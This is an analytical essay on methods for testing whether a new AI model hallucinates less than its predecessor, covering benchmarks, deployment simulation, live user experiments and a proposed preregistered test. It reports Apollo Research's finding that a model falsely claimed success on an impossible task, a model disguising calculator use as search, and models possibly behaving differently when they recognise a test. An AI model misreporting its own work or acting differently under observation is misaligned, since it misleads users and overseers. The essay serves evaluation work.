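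The results for Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, seem to conflict. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors". Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sol had slightly better accuracy and index scores, but a higher hallucination rate.

Both results can be right. At the assumed accuracy of 59%, Sol would have answered 38% of questions wrong, about the same as GPT-5.5's 37%, and its hallucination rate would have risen mainly because it abstained even less. OpenAI's response-level rate can fall just because answers get shorter, whereas on AA-Omniscience models give only the answer, without an explanation. OpenAI also doesn't say in the hallucination section of its card whether the models could search the web. If they could, better searching would have lowered the error rate OpenAI measured without affecting AA-Omniscience.

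The outside result makes a general improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol harder to believe, though it doesn't refute OpenAI's result. On short questions answered from memory, Sol appears to have been slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to answer correctly, but slightly less likely to say so when it didn't have the answer.

Independent tests can still be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions written by GPT-5 may be worded in a way that suits OpenAI's models. They also checked the questions' difficulty on existing models, which can favour newer ones, as with user-flagged prompts. All the questions are in English. Each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions that model failed, so two models' rates describe different sets of questions. The share of all questions answered wrongly is easier to interpret when comparing a successor with its predecessor.

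### False claims about documents and completed work

A model may make false statements that don't depend on remembering facts, such as misreporting what a contract says or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Even with only 50 samples per model, this difference would be three times its standard error. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were more accurate than its predecessor's. These results suggest that a new model can state facts more accurately than its predecessor while misreporting its own work more often, though a single impossible task is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

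For documents, Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each piece of work against the source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement, much as a law firm would judge a memo with an invented clause. But the score combines hallucination with general competence, so a new model could score higher than its predecessor by doing better legal work while hallucinating just as often. Publishing the share of tasks that failed only because of a hallucination would separate the two.

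### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the artificial questions of most benchmarks by having a new model answer at points taken from real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the predecessor, and delete everything after each chosen message.
2. Have the successor write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
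3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for a model grader, and use it to count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the successor and compare the rates.

The researchers choose the messages at random, so the prompts are as hard as the ones people ordinarily send. The models also seem unable to tell the simulation from real use. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all samples from conventional tests. This could matter for hallucination if a model is more careful when it recognizes a test.

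The study also gives a reason to distrust prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them. Among disallowed-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, while OpenAI's challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it in only 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because no model failed any of the extremism prompts, and 13 cases are too few for a precise estimate. But OpenAI's user-flagged hallucination prompts also come from past failures, and they might be just as poor at predicting changes in ordinary use.

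The simulation is less reliable for absolute rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 responses might correspond to an actual rate of 10. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

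OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives a separate median error of 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. This error comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it measures only how realistic the simulation is and excludes any change in what users ask. For disallowed content, the median error was 1.2-fold.

The category closest to hallucination, fabricated facts (which excludes honest mistakes), has given particular trouble. Williams and colleagues published these rates:

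| Fabricated facts | Cases per 100,000 responses |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, real use | 268 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast from the simulation | 127 |
| GPT-5.4, real use | 322 |

The forecast suggested that the rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth. Comparing one simulation with another, as OpenAI did for the GPT-5.6 card, avoids such errors only if the simulation misses a similar share of cases for both models. If two models fabricated facts at the same rate, a simulation that caught 40% of the first model's fabrications and 50% of the second's would show a rate 25% higher for the second.

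OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had partly caused the apparent rise in fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 card. It doesn't explain how this could cause false alarms, but a model might invent a name or date to replace a deleted one that it would have had in the original conversation. A model more inclined to do this would then look less honest than it is in use. Because OpenAI later changed the simulation, the card's forecast never got the test that the method's fifth step is meant to provide.

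The simulation also covers only part of what people do with these models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, requests from software developers and conversations with attached files, so questions about an uploaded contract aren't included. They simulated only one response per conversation. That response may follow several of the predecessor's answers, and if one of them contains a mistake, the successor may repeat it.

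Even so, the method could answer the question most readers have about hallucination. OpenAI notes that it could be applied to any property of a model's responses. For example, OpenAI's web-connected grader could count ordinary factual errors in both models' simulated responses. Fabricated facts are so rare that detecting a 10% fall from 300 cases per 100,000 would take about 500,000 responses per model. But if we assume, purely for illustration, that 5% of ordinary responses contain a factual error, about 28,000 responses per model would be enough to detect a 10% fall. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, so the number of responses isn't the obstacle.

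Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of these conversations, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% by guessing. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders also lack the hidden reasoning that the grader needs for some categories, but this is less of a problem for factual errors, which anyone can check from the answer alone.

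### Experiments with live users

In a live experiment, a company randomly assigns users to the old or the new model during the same weeks, so changes over time affect both groups. Simulations and before-and-after comparisons lack this control. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than it changed when a new model arrived, though updates to the standing instructions may explain some of this. Comparing the successor's first month with the predecessor's last could therefore mistake a change in the season or the news for a change in the model.

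OpenAI runs such experiments, and its August card for GPT-5.6 includes self-harm results from them. For hallucination, the card includes only results from the three prompt sets.

User reports are an unreliable measure of factual errors, because users often ask about things they don't know. Suppose each model answers 100,000 questions and makes an error in 10,000 of the answers. Users flag 3% of the predecessor's errors but only 2% of the successor's, because the successor's errors sound more plausible. The company would receive 300 reports about the predecessor and 200 about the successor. The successor would appear to hallucinate less, although it makes errors just as often and they are harder to notice.

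Votes have a similar weakness. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh for text in late April 2026, at the setting that had the second-highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The voters may have been right, since a good answer also needs to be clear and useful, but we can't tell from their choices which model states fewer falsehoods. Unprompted complaints are even weaker evidence, because they rise with the number of users and press coverage.

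A company can avoid relying on users' judgment by drawing a random sample of responses from both groups and checking the facts itself. But this doesn't correct for changes in what people ask. In another invented example, the successor's error rate is a quarter lower than the predecessor's on both easy and hard questions, but its users soon trust it with harder ones.

| | Error rate, easy questions | Error rate, hard questions | Share of hard questions | Overall error rate |
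| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predecessor | 2% | 20% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Successor | 1.5% | 15% | 40% | 6.9% |

Users of the better model see more errors. Both results are correct, because the overall rate describes what people experience and the rates by difficulty describe the model. To isolate the model, the company could count only the first message each person sends after assignment, before they can adapt. It should also hide the model's name, because people may behave differently if they know they have the new one.

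Users are randomly assigned, and one user may send hundreds of messages about the same subject. The standard error should therefore be clustered by user, for the same reason that claims from one response shouldn't be treated as independent.

### A test that could decide the matter

A fair test of whether a new model hallucinates less than its predecessor would combine the realism of ordinary conversations with the control of a benchmark. Existing methods are enough for such a test, but developers haven't yet published one.

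The testers would collect about 10,000 factual requests, one per person, from volunteers who use a range of assistants. They would use only opening messages, so that neither model has to continue from the other's answers. They would collect the requests after both models had finished training, and would choose which to keep without looking at either model's answers.

Both models would answer every prompt within the same few hours and in random order, so that changes to web pages affect them equally. The testers would record each model's exact version, reasoning effort and standing instructions, and whether web search was on. The main comparison should use the settings most people have. A second run without search would show how much of any difference comes from search.

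**Grading.** A grader from a third company would mark whether each response contains a false claim, without knowing which model wrote it. Artificial Analysis chose its grader by comparing four candidates with human grading, which is a sensible method to follow, though using a Google grader to mark Google's models is not ideal. Experts, who also wouldn't know which model wrote each response, would then recheck every prompt on which the models differed and a random sample of the rest. If the models differed on 11% of the prompts, as in the earlier example, the experts would recheck those 1,100 prompts and perhaps 1,000 others. Each of the 1,000 would count as about nine prompts in the final estimate.

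Before collecting any answers, the testers would publish the main measure, the equivalence margin and the planned analysis. If the models differed on 11% of the prompts, 10,000 prompts would be enough to detect a difference of 1 percentage point with 80% power, or to show equivalence within 1 point if the true rates were the same. The testers should also decide beforehand how to treat abstentions, and report them separately, since a model could otherwise come out ahead by declining to answer.

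Williams and colleagues show why publishing such details in advance is useful. They registered their hypotheses and scoring rules and froze their forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their registered figures gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, a copying error that made their method look better. They found the error during the analysis, corrected it and reported the results with and without the correction. Readers could see what the correction changed only because the original figures were public.

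For each prompt, the testers would publish each model's mark, the number of claims in its response, the length of the response and whether the model abstained. They could do this even if privacy prevented them from releasing the prompts. Anyone could then count the questions on which the two models' marks differ, apply their own margin or look at medical questions alone. Releasing a tenth of the prompts, as Artificial Analysis does, would let outsiders check the grading.

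The result would hold only for those versions and settings, and for what people were asking at the time. If the company also ran a live experiment, the testers could grade a random sample from both groups a month or two after release, when users would have begun to adapt to the new model.
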